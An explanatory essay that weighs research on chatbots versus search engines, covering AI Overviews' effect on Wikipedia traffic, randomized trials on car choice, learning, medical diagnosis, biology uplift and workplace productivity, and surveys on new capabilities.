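Websites can lose readers even if nobody searches less, because people who see an AI Overview on Google may not need to open a page. When a chatbot replaces a search, both the search and the visit disappear. In both cases, the publisher sees the same drop in visitors from Google.

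The decline that Padilla and colleagues found can't be due to AI Overviews, because their data end in 2023 and Google didn't launch the feature across the United States until May 2024. To measure the effect of the Overviews, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the fact that they arrived in America first. Germany and France didn't get them by default until 2025. The researchers took about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German, and compared how many visits each version received from search engines. The calculation again needs only four numbers:

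| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 – April 2024 | May – December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German articles kept 89.2%, so English articles had about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend. A similar comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. The researchers estimate the total loss at about 100 million visits a month.

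German articles lost nearly 11% of their visits without AI Overviews, so most of the fall in English visits had some other cause. The time of year probably explains part of it, and chatbots may explain some too. Germans could also use ChatGPT, so the comparison largely cancels out its effect, unless Americans took it up faster during those months.

The effect on people who had AI Overviews was probably larger than 5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all the loss was there, American visits from search engines fell by 12 to 14%. The actual drop may be somewhat smaller, because Google extended the feature to other countries during 2024.

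Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also describe a two-week experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), with about 1,000 users, in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results. But Gholami and colleagues found that people visited more websites in search-only sessions with an AI Overview (17.2) than in those without (12.1). They suggest that people use the time they save to visit other sites, but warn that Google shows Overviews for the kinds of question that lead to more browsing.

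The study also has a simpler problem, which is that it counted a session as having an AI Overview if at least one appeared. If one search in five produces an Overview, a session with two searches has a 36% chance of including one, and a session with twenty has a 99% chance. Sessions with Overviews therefore tend to have more searches, and people who search more visit more sites. Adjusting for session length reduced the gap but may not have removed this bias. The experiment and the Wikipedia comparison are better evidence.

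### Search volumes in 2026

OpenAI's Adam Fry said in an interview that ChatGPT's search volume is about a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that make ChatGPT search the web (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

The household data give a very different ratio. Shi and colleagues counted 61.7 million Google searches and 409,133 ChatGPT sessions in the ten months to July 2025, or about 150 searches per session. But a session can contain many questions, and the data cover only American desktop computers and end more than a year before OpenAI's announcement, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to growth since then. Even in that period, about a fifth as many households used ChatGPT as used Google,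 which is close to OpenAI's figure.

Even if OpenAI's figure is right, it doesn't mean that Google has lost a fifth of its searches. People may ask ChatGPT things they would never have searched for, or ask both ChatGPT and Google. Google's query growth was also at a five-year high in October 2026.

That growth doesn't contradict the household studies either. If 30% of Google's users took up a chatbot and each then searched 22% less, Google's total searches would fall by 6.6%, assuming those users had previously searched as much as everyone else. New users or longer conversations in AI Mode could more than offset that drop, so Google could report record growth even while the users who took up a chatbot searched less than before.

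## Chatbots and search engines compared on the same task

Browsing records show which tool people choose, but not which one gives them better results. For that, researchers run randomized experiments.

### Why the control group needs a search engine

Suppose 300 people take a quiz about tenants' rights. A hundred get no help and answer 40% of the questions correctly. Another hundred can use a search engine, the last hundred can use a chatbot, and both groups get 75% right. A trial without the search group would show that the chatbot raised scores by 35 points, but not that a search engine would have raised them just as much.

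Leaving search out of a comparison can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* reports that undergraduates who used ChatGPT scored lower on a test than a control group that used traditional study methods. This is a reason not to replace those methods with ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is worse than search, because students who spent the same time on Google might have scored just as badly.

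Trials also differ in whether the chatbot replaces the search engine or is added to it. Some give one group only a chatbot and the other only a search engine. Others let everyone search and give one group a chatbot as well. These designs can give different results, because a chatbot that is worse than a search engine may still help someone who can use both. Most chatbot users still search, so giving people both tools is closer to ordinary life, but giving them only one tests more directly whether a chatbot is a better search engine.

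The search engine also has to work without AI answers, so researchers usually exclude them or build a plain search page that shows results from Bing or Brave. The drawback is that people then use a stripped-down version of a tool they know well.

### Choosing a car

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023; later version 2025) asked 90 Americans to choose vehicles for a delivery business. For each of five pairs of SUVs, participants had to find which had more cargo space relative to its length. Of these participants, 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered from its training and had no access to earlier questions. The others used a plain search engine built on Bing.

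Four of the pairs were routine. The researchers chose the fifth because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. That pair included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per decision | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Complexity of queries, out of 5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
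| Correct on the routine pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People using the GPT-3.5 tool asked fewer but more complicated questions, took about half as long and enjoyed it much more. The small difference in accuracy on the routine pairs could easily be due to chance.

On the fifth pair, 30 of the 51 people asked the tool only one question. It gave 23 of them the wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong vehicle. Most had pasted the full instructions into the tool. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all got correct figures and chose correctly. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was oddly small for such a large car. This is overreliance, which means accepting a tool's answer when you should have checked or rejected it.

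At the end, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

### Speed, accuracy and confidence

These results can show how a tool might be faster but worse in every other way. Suppose someone has to make 100 decisions like these, and 20 of them are as difficult for the model as the fifth pair, the same proportion as in the experiment. Suppose also that users of either tool feel 90% sure of their choices on average. The 90% figure is invented, because the researchers asked about the tool's reliability but not about confidence in each decision.

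| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 340 minutes | 160 minutes |
| Correct on 80 routine decisions | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| Correct on 20 difficult decisions | 18.6 | 9.4 |
| Correct overall | 92.4 | 85.6 |
| Average confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −2.4 points | +4.4 points |

The GPT-3.5 tool saves three hours and leads to about seven more mistakes, or one extra mistake for every 26 minutes saved. The time saved is worth the extra mistakes for someone choosing a film to watch, but not for someone buying vans.

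Users of the GPT-3.5 tool were more overconfident on difficult decisions than the overall figures suggest. On those decisions, they were 90% sure but only 47% right. This matters because people who feel sure see no reason to check further.

If the tool's three-point lead on routine decisions is real, the tool would be both faster and more accurate overall as long as fewer than about 6% of decisions were difficult (0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.46)). So the comparison depends heavily on how often the model is wrong, which this experiment doesn't measure, because the researchers picked the fifth pair for its error.

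GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. A chatbot today would probably search for the two measurements and link to a page that lists them. It is less clear whether people have become better at noticing a wrong figure.

### Choosing a night out

A search for cargo space has a right answer, but in other searches people don't know exactly what they want. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) found that chatbots have a smaller advantage in the second kind of search. They would be expected to have a bigger one, because you can ask a chatbot for a romantic evening but can't select one from a menu.

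The researchers asked people from New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from several thousand New York City listings copied from Ticketmaster. One group used menus for the date and type of event, plus a keyword box. Another had only a chat window. The third had the menus and a search box that ran on a language model. Some participants had a chance of winning tickets to the event they chose, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. The researchers then measured how much people valued their choice, using a bidding procedure in which people do best by bidding honestly.

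People who had both menus and AI valued their chosen event about 22% more than people who had only the chat window. The chat-only group also took 26% longer and was less satisfied. People looking for a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with chat alone, but those who were exploring did worse.

Allu and Kagan give two reasons. Without a menu, people guessed what was in the catalog, so they searched too narrowly or asked for events that weren't there. They also put their effort into writing prompts and then often took one of the first suggestions without looking carefully at the rest.

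The results did not differ significantly whether the chat ran on gpt-4.1-mini or the newer gpt-5.2 or gpt-5.4. Allu and Kagan conclude that companies should spend money on designing the interface instead of on better models. That conclusion is too broad for the experiment to support. To keep the comparison fair, they made sure that the same query would bring up the same events in all three groups, and the models they varied only put those results into words. A stronger model could have run several searches and compared the results, but the design didn't allow this.

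The result about the empty chat window is more convincing, though the comparison was with a shop's own filters, not a web search engine. The group with both AI and menus did no better or worse than the group with menus alone.

Stephanie Wang and colleagues ran an experiment on AI answers within Google, which Lazuk (2026) introduced to search marketers in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. They tracked more than 1,000 people and found that with AI, fewer of them went on to other websites and their experience was no better, according to Montti (2026) in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*. The experiment compared two versions of a search engine, so it doesn't show how a separate chatbot would do, but it is another case where people gained less from AI than one might expect.

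### Learning about a topic

People trying to learn something may learn less if they finish sooner. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments on this with 10,462 participants.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used Google or ChatGPT to find out how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. In the second, 1,979 people all received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. This made it possible to rule out worse facts from ChatGPT as the explanation for any difference between the groups. The third compared Google's ordinary links with its AI Overviews, so both groups used a Google product.

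People who learned from summaries spent less time on it and said they had learned fewer new things. Their advice was shorter and less original, and other people were less likely to adopt it. The differences remained even when the summaries came with live web links.

This is good evidence that people put less into their advice after reading a summary, but weaker evidence about what they knew, because writing advice isn't a test of knowledge. Participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so those who got a neat summary had little reason to keep reading. Someone who planned to act on the answers might ask the chatbot a few more questions. But Hedrih notes that the results held in later experiments on subjects that mattered personally to the participants.

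*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) compared students who used a language model to research a scientific question with students who used a search engine. Those who used the language model made less mental effort, but their work had less depth.

A newer trial found no such difference. In *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026), 194 people looked into a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They listed arguments for and against, used either a chatbot running on gpt-5-mini or a plain search engine for as long as they liked, and then listed arguments again.

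| | Search engine | gpt-5-mini chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterward | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Quality of reasoning, out of 4 | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Time spent with the tool | 329 seconds | 479 seconds |

The chatbot users did as well as the search group on both measures of learning, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but took 46% longer. They gained about 0.35 new arguments per minute, compared with 0.47 for the search group.

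Reading time might explain why the two sets of experiments disagree. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, chatbot users read for less time than the search group and seem to have learned less, while chatbot users in this trial read for longer and learned as much. This is only a guess, since nobody assigned people a fixed reading time.

A study of 194 people could also have missed a real difference. The published averages and standard errors are compatible with chatbot users listing anywhere from 0.4 fewer to 0.8 more new arguments than search users. Most people have already heard the arguments about school uniforms, so they had little to learn from either tool.

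The 2024 study *Easy Come, Easy Go?* compared learning from a book, the web and a GPT chatbot by having people draw maps of the concepts they had learned. The maps were about equally deep in all three groups, though people who used the book may have remembered more later.

### Writing essays with a chatbot or a search engine

The best-known experiment in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), has one of the smallest samples. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays while sensors recorded the electrical activity in their brains. Each person used a language model, a search engine or no tools. According to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*, the model was GPT-4o, the participants were mostly college students with 20 minutes for each essay, and the search group got no AI-generated answers.

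Kosmyna and colleagues measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain was linked. These links were weakest in the language-model group and strongest in people who wrote unaided. The language-model group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. The researchers warned of possible long-term harm to learning.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, calculated that it needed about 159 participants. The study had 18 in each group, and only 18 in total came back for a fourth session, in which people switched between the model and no tools. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

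They also found problems with the statistics. Kosmyna and colleagues may have run up to 1,000 tests on the brain recordings and didn't clearly explain how they allowed for the false positives this would produce. They counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so people in a group with fewer such connections didn't necessarily have less active brains. Their paper also gives opposite directions for one fourth-session result in two places.

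The quoting result is much harder to dismiss. According to a passage reproduced in the blog post *Seriously?*, 15 of the 18 people in the language-model group failed to quote their own essay correctly, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. If the tools made no difference, a gap that large between two groups would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments.

Students who used ChatGPT may have had trouble quoting their essays because it wrote much of the text. Those who used a search engine remembered their essays as well as those who used no tools, so outside help alone wasn't the problem. Having ChatGPT write a text is different from using it to look things up, and the experiment doesn't show that both have the same effect.

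### Judging symptoms and diagnosing patients

Health questions are among the most common things people ask chatbots, and the models do well on medical exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues tested whether this ability helps the public. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine.

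When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, compared with about 47% in the control group. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

The transcripts show that the models named a relevant condition in only about 70% of the actual conversations, though they could have done so in about 95% of cases. One reason is that users left out symptoms when they first described the problem, as happened in more than half of a small sample of conversations. Users then reported a relevant condition in only about 34% of cases, so they often left it out of their answer even when the chatbot had mentioned it. The right suggestion usually came alongside wrong ones, and users had no good way to choose between them.

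A search engine also can't take into account a symptom the user doesn't type. But a web page about a condition normally lists all its main symptoms, so a reader may recognize one they hadn't thought to mention. That may be why the control group did better, though the trial wasn't designed to test this explanation.

All three models date from 2024. A newer one may be better at asking about missing symptoms, which would help with the first loss more than the second. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache doesn't have to remember details from a description, though they may be too worried to think clearly.

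Doctors know which facts matter, so they should lose less information when they use a chatbot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. All of them could use conventional resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, prompted by the researchers, scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only conventional resources.

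So the doctors had access to a chatbot that did better than they did, but hardly benefited from it. They may not have known how to prompt it well, or may have trusted their own diagnosis when it disagreed with the chatbot's. The second would be underreliance, which is just as hard to avoid as overreliance if you can't tell which diagnosis is right.

In a second trial, published in 2025, Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients, a question that often has no single correct answer. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with conventional resources alone, but they took about two minutes longer per case.

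### Novices with a model and novices with the internet

AI safety researchers study whether a model could help an untrained person do something dangerous. They have reason to let the control group use a search engine, because the model adds little risk if a Google search gives the same help. They call the difference between the group with the model and the control group "uplift."

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, who worked on written tasks related to biological threats. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. The GPT-4 groups did slightly better, but not by enough to rule out chance.

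The research organization Active Site later studied the question in a real laboratory, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a series of standard laboratory procedures. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core set, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but again chance could explain the differences.

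Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on tasks done entirely on a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. As in the health trials, the models alone often did better than novices using them.

A model can supply most of what someone needs to answer a written question. In a lab, a beginner still has to do the physical work and may not know which part of a failed experiment to describe to the model. That would explain why the uplift was so much larger on a computer than in the lab, though the studies also differed in their tasks and participants. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, so neither gives a reliable upper limit on what a novice could do with a model today.

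### Getting people to check

Search results give people some warning of errors because different pages can contradict each other. If one page lists a car's cargo space as 47 cubic feet and another as 90, the reader can see that the figures need checking. A chatbot usually gives one figure. It may add a link, but the browsing data showed that people rarely follow these links.

Spatharioti and colleagues added the missing warning in a second experiment, in which all 120 participants compared SUVs using a tool built on GPT-3. For some, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who also saw the more certain figures highlighted in green.

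Most people who saw a warning asked the tool again. This helped because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. A real chatbot might repeat its mistake, or give a wrong answer with high confidence, in which case no red highlight would appear. The experiment shows that people will check an answer if something prompts them to, but not that checking with the same chatbot is enough.

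Some people check a chatbot's answers without being told to. For *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, Capra and Arguello watched ten students use GPT-3.5 and Bing side by side in March 2023. Several began with the chatbot to get an overview and a list of terms, then searched for each term to learn more. One student with a background in biology expected to recognize a wrong answer about osmosis. But others said the chatbot was most useful for subjects they knew least about, where they would be least likely to spot a mistake.

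For people who won't check the answers, the most important difference is how often each tool is wrong, and on some subjects chatbots may now be the safer choice. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports on a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked both kinds of tool about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. No members of the public took part, though, and someone who half believes a story may ask about it quite differently from a journalist testing a chatbot.

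## Work that a search engine could not have returned

The experiments above compared chatbots and search engines on tasks that either could help with. For many requests that comparison is impossible, because a search engine has nothing suitable to return. No page contains a calmer version of one customer's letter or a program written for one person's photographs. But we can't tell from this how much the customer gained from the chatbot, since she could probably have rewritten the letter herself.

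### Faster, better or new

A chatbot can make the same work faster, make it better, or lead to work that nobody would otherwise have done (a new capability). Each gain needs its own test, but companies often report them together. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), 75% of surveyed workers said that AI had improved "either the speed or quality" of their output, so we can't tell how many reported faster work, better work or both.

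| Gain | Test | A result that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Give people the same task with and without the model, require the same standard, and compare total time, including checking | The draft takes 5 minutes and the corrections take 40 |
| Quality | Give both groups the same task and the same time, and have judges score the results without knowing who used the model | The model's version is longer and smoother but has more mistakes |
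| New capability | Find out what the person would have done without the model | They would have used other software, or paid somebody |

People may leave a task undone because they lack the skill or because it isn't worth their time. Experiments are good at testing for missing skill, because researchers can see whether the control group fails. To find out what people wouldn't have bothered to do, researchers usually have to ask them.

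Counting tasks that people would not otherwise have done can inflate estimates of the time AI saves. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken people without AI. The average was 1.4 hours, and Claude estimated that AI cut the time by 80%. At those rates, 100 tasks would take 28 hours instead of 140, saving 112 hours. But suppose people would never have done 27 of those tasks without Claude. The other 73 would have taken them 102 hours, so the saving is 74 hours, plus 27 results that wouldn't otherwise exist. Anthropic's estimate also leaves out the time people spend checking the output after the conversation. Half an hour of checking per task would reduce the saving to 24 hours.

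### One letter and one program

Suppose the woman with the broadband complaint has written: "Your engineer has failed to turn up THREE times, on March 3, 9 and 17, I've lost a day's pay every time, and your call center is a joke." She pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks for a calmer version that might still get her some money.

The model might return: "Your engineer missed appointments on March 3, 9 and 17, and I lost a day's pay each time. Please refund those days and confirm a new appointment by March 31."

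Any template would have supplied the polite phrasing, and the dates and the lost pay came from her. A search engine could not have returned the choice of what to keep and what to drop, because that depends on her draft and on what she wants. The model also added the March 31 deadline, which was in neither her letter nor her instruction. She can easily catch that, because she knows what happened and the letter takes a minute to read. If the new version also cited a rule on compensation, she would have to look it up, and a search engine would be useful for that.

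Her program for renaming photographs is harder to check, because she can't read code. The chatbot writes about twenty lines of Python, a common programming language. The program reads the date that the camera stored in each file and changes a name like IMG_2041.jpg to 2024-08-17_142305.jpg. Many published scripts do the same thing.

But she took some photographs in bursts, several in the same second, so the program would give them the same name. On a Mac, a Python program that gives a file a name already in use replaces the earlier file without warning, so she would lose pictures. Other files are scans of old prints and carry the date of the scan. When she sees her parents' 1974 wedding dated 2019, she tells the chatbot, which adds a rule to take the year from the folder's name. A web page might explain either problem, but none has a program that handles both for her folders.

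A programmer would probably have anticipated the problem with bursts. Someone who doesn't program can still protect herself by running the program on a copy of the folder and counting the files before and after. If the copy had 412 files before and has 409 afterward, something has gone wrong.

Whether the program saved her time or gave her a new capability depends on what she would otherwise have done. The transcript could be the same in either case, so we can't tell which from usage records.

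### What people ask for at work

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing (requests for an output) at work as they are outside it. Outside work, Asking is still the largest category.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), published in October, sorts work messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) gives the main US results for the first quarter of 2026. Making decisions and solving problems came first, at 21.6% of work messages, followed by thinking creatively (15.6%) and writing up or recording information (11.8%).

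These labels describe the user's work, so they don't show whether the model produced anything. A manager deciding between two suppliers might ask the model which to choose (exploring) or ask it for a spreadsheet comparing them (production), and both requests count as making a decision. "Thinking creatively" is also mixed, because O*NET uses it for designing and making things as well as for having ideas. Of the three labels, only writing up information is mostly production.

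In the year to early 2026, requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of US work messages to ChatGPT, while "interacting with computers", which includes programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. These figures leave out company accounts and Codex, where much of the programming probably went, so they don't show that work use is becoming more like search. Across 74 countries, the ten most common activities fell from 56.0% of work messages to 51.1% between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so people are bringing a slightly wider range of work to ChatGPT.

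Another weakness of the activity labels is that they show AI use concentrated in fewer tasks than workers report. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a national sample of American workers, showing them the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asking which ones they did and which they used AI for. The ten most common tasks accounted for 22% of AI use in the survey, compared with 46 to 61% in the chat records of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

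Bick and colleagues think the chat records are too concentrated in a few tasks because a classifier usually has no information about the user's job. When a lawyer asks for changes to a contract, the classifier has only a request to edit a document. It labeled more than 15% of OpenAI's chats as editing written materials, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations where O*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of something else, such as preparing a report. Chat records are therefore better evidence that people want text changed than of what the text is for. David Deming is an author of both this study and OpenAI's 2025 count, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival.

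Many requests to language models come from automated software rather than a person typing. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) studies 6,003 automations that people had published as templates for n8n, a platform where users build a process by connecting steps on a screen, such as fetching an email, calling a language model and saving a file. One template checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, sorts new messages into categories such as inquiries and billing, and saves a draft reply to each.

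| Main task of the language model | Share of templates |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 31.1% |
| Extracting information | 18.3% |
| Planning and carrying out several steps | 16.6% |
| Classifying | 9.7% |
| Answering questions | 8.5% |
| Summarizing | 7.0% |
| Analyzing data and reporting | 6.7% |
| Everything else | about 2% |

Question answering is the closest task to search, but it includes answering from a company's own documents. Extracting, classifying and summarizing make up 35% of templates, and they mostly involve material that passes through the workflow, such as incoming emails or invoices, which a search engine can't sort.

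These shares count each template once, whether thousands of businesses run it all day or nobody runs it, so they don't measure model use. The sample also favors production, because people don't build an automation to look something up once. The labels seem sound. Tang and colleagues had a language model assign them and agreed with it on 192 of 200 templates they checked by hand. A keyword method got only 81 right, largely because words like "extract" and "process" appear in descriptions of all sorts of workflows.

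### Experiments on speed and quality

Early studies found that chatbots made work faster and better. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations, and let half use ChatGPT. Those who could use it took about 40% less time, and judges scored their work about 18% higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer-support agents at a company that was gradually introducing a tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Newer agents gained the most, and the most experienced gained little.

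Other researchers soon found that the benefit depends on the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers at Boston Consulting Group did realistic consulting tasks. GPT-4 made them faster and better at most of these, but the researchers had designed one task to be beyond the model. In another case of overreliance, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get that task right than those without it.

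The best-known negative result came in July 2025 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. With AI, they took 19% longer. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still thought it had saved 20%.

The trial had only 16 programmers, and the tools they used are now far out of date. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, but many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and kept some of those tasks out of the trial. In early 2026, METR said that programmers were probably faster with AI by then, but its new data were too distorted to show by how much. The original 16 programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time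 AI saves them.

Gains on single tasks also may not show up in a whole job. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to payroll records and found essentially no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. Users said they saved about 3% of their time. About 8% of workers also had new tasks because of chatbots, including some people who didn't use them. For example, a teacher may now have to check essays for signs of ChatGPT, which adds work without enabling the teacher to do anything new.

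### Doing a job you were never trained for

To test whether a chatbot gives people new abilities, researchers need participants who lack a skill and a control group that can use everything except the model. BCG ran such an experiment with academics from Boston University and researchers from OpenAI, giving 480 of its general consultants data-science tasks that would normally go to a specialist. Half the consultants used GPT-4 after a short training session. The others were trained to use older resources such as Stack Overflow, so they were much like people with a search engine.

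Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. One was to write Python code that cleaned and combined two sets of sales data and picked out the top customers. Another was to build a model that predicted soccer results, and the third was to find and correct mistakes in statistical work. To set a benchmark, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI.

| Score on the coding task, as a share of the data scientists' benchmark | With GPT-4 | Without it |
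|---|---|---|
| All consultants | 86% | 37% |
| Consultants who had never written code | 84% | 29% |

Many of the consultants without GPT-4 got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first few columns. Those with it finished about 10% faster than the data scientists. One consultant said, "I've become a coder now and I don't know how to code". This is the clearest evidence that a chatbot can give people something that web pages don't. Stack Overflow has answers to most of the problems in the task, but a beginner couldn't find, understand and combine them in 90 minutes.

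The 49-point gap still overstates the new capability. According to BCG, most of its consultants know the basics of data cleaning and often do it with software that needs no code. In ordinary work they might have produced the same list of customers without Python, or asked a data scientist for it. Their experience also helped them recognize a wrong result, so someone who had never cleaned data would have had more trouble supervising the model.

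The soccer task was much harder for the model. Consultants with GPT-4 were 15 percentage points more likely to choose a suitable machine-learning method and apply it properly, but they were also more likely to be misled, especially if they pasted in the whole task at once. People with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 points higher than novices on all three tasks, including one that involved no code. BCG attributes this to programming, which teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, similarly said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it.

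The consultants didn't keep the skill without the tool. At the end, everyone took a test without AI that covered all three tasks, and those who had done the coding task scored no better on coding than those who hadn't. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, compare the model to a powered suit that makes you stronger only while you wear it.

That result is weaker evidence about longer use. The consultants had 90 minutes, didn't know there would be a test, and had no reason to learn Python. Someone who uses a chatbot to write code every week for a year may well learn some. But many people just want a spreadsheet fixed, and they benefit without learning the skill as long as they can still use the model.

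### Work that people say they would not have done

In a study Anthropic published in late 2025, its own engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60% of their work, and estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Their examples included expanding projects, building nice-to-have dashboards, and trying out ideas that weren't worth doing by hand. Most of them could have written the code themselves, so Claude mainly changed which work was worth doing.

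The 27% is less precise than it looks. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked how much of the work fit the description "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't", and offered five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, each answer could be off by up to 10 points in either direction, so the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. An engineer who thought the figure was zero had to choose the lowest range, which would then count as 10%.

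People are also poor judges of what would have happened otherwise. Without Claude, the same person might have built the dashboard six months later, or a colleague might have built it. Anthropic's staff know Claude unusually well and work for the company that sells it. Axios notes that Anthropic benefits when its technology looks revolutionary, because that attracts users and investors. The staff's estimate is still a sign that the share isn't close to zero among people who use these tools heavily, and their examples are modest enough to be believable.

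In OpenAI's enterprise survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, 75% said they could now complete tasks they previously couldn't, such as analyzing spreadsheets or building small technical tools. This is much higher than Anthropic's 27%, but it is a share of people rather than a share of work, and a worker could answer yes because of a single spreadsheet formula they couldn't have written themselves. The survey also covered only companies that had already bought OpenAI's product.

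OpenAI adds that coding messages from employees outside engineering, IT and research grew by an average of 36% in six months. The figure supports OpenAI's interpretation that people are taking on new kinds of work, but only if it means messages per employee. Total messages from OpenAI's enterprise customers grew about eightfold in a year, or nearly threefold every six months at a steady rate. If 36% is the growth in the total number of coding messages, coding was becoming a smaller share of these employees' messages.

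Usage records can at least show whether people ask for help with work outside their own field. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) matched more than 800,000 work messages to the senders' jobs.

- 61.5% were generic, such as writing emails or scheduling.
- 21.8% were about the user's own occupation.
- 16.8% were about tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation, such as a designer writing advertising copy.

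Leaving out the generic messages raises the last figure from 16.8% to 43.5% (16.8 ÷ (16.8 + 21.8)). OpenAI emphasizes the higher figure, but 16.8% is a better measure of how common such work is.

People who use ChatGPT for tasks from another occupation may already have been able to do them. One of the most common crossovers is calculating financial data, which plenty of salespeople could do before ChatGPT. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they can't observe whether the user could have done the task alone, or whether anyone used the output. But they found slightly more crossover among typical users in workspaces of two to five people (18.9%) than in those of more than 100 (16.3%), which would make sense if people in small firms turn to ChatGPT because they have no specialist to ask.

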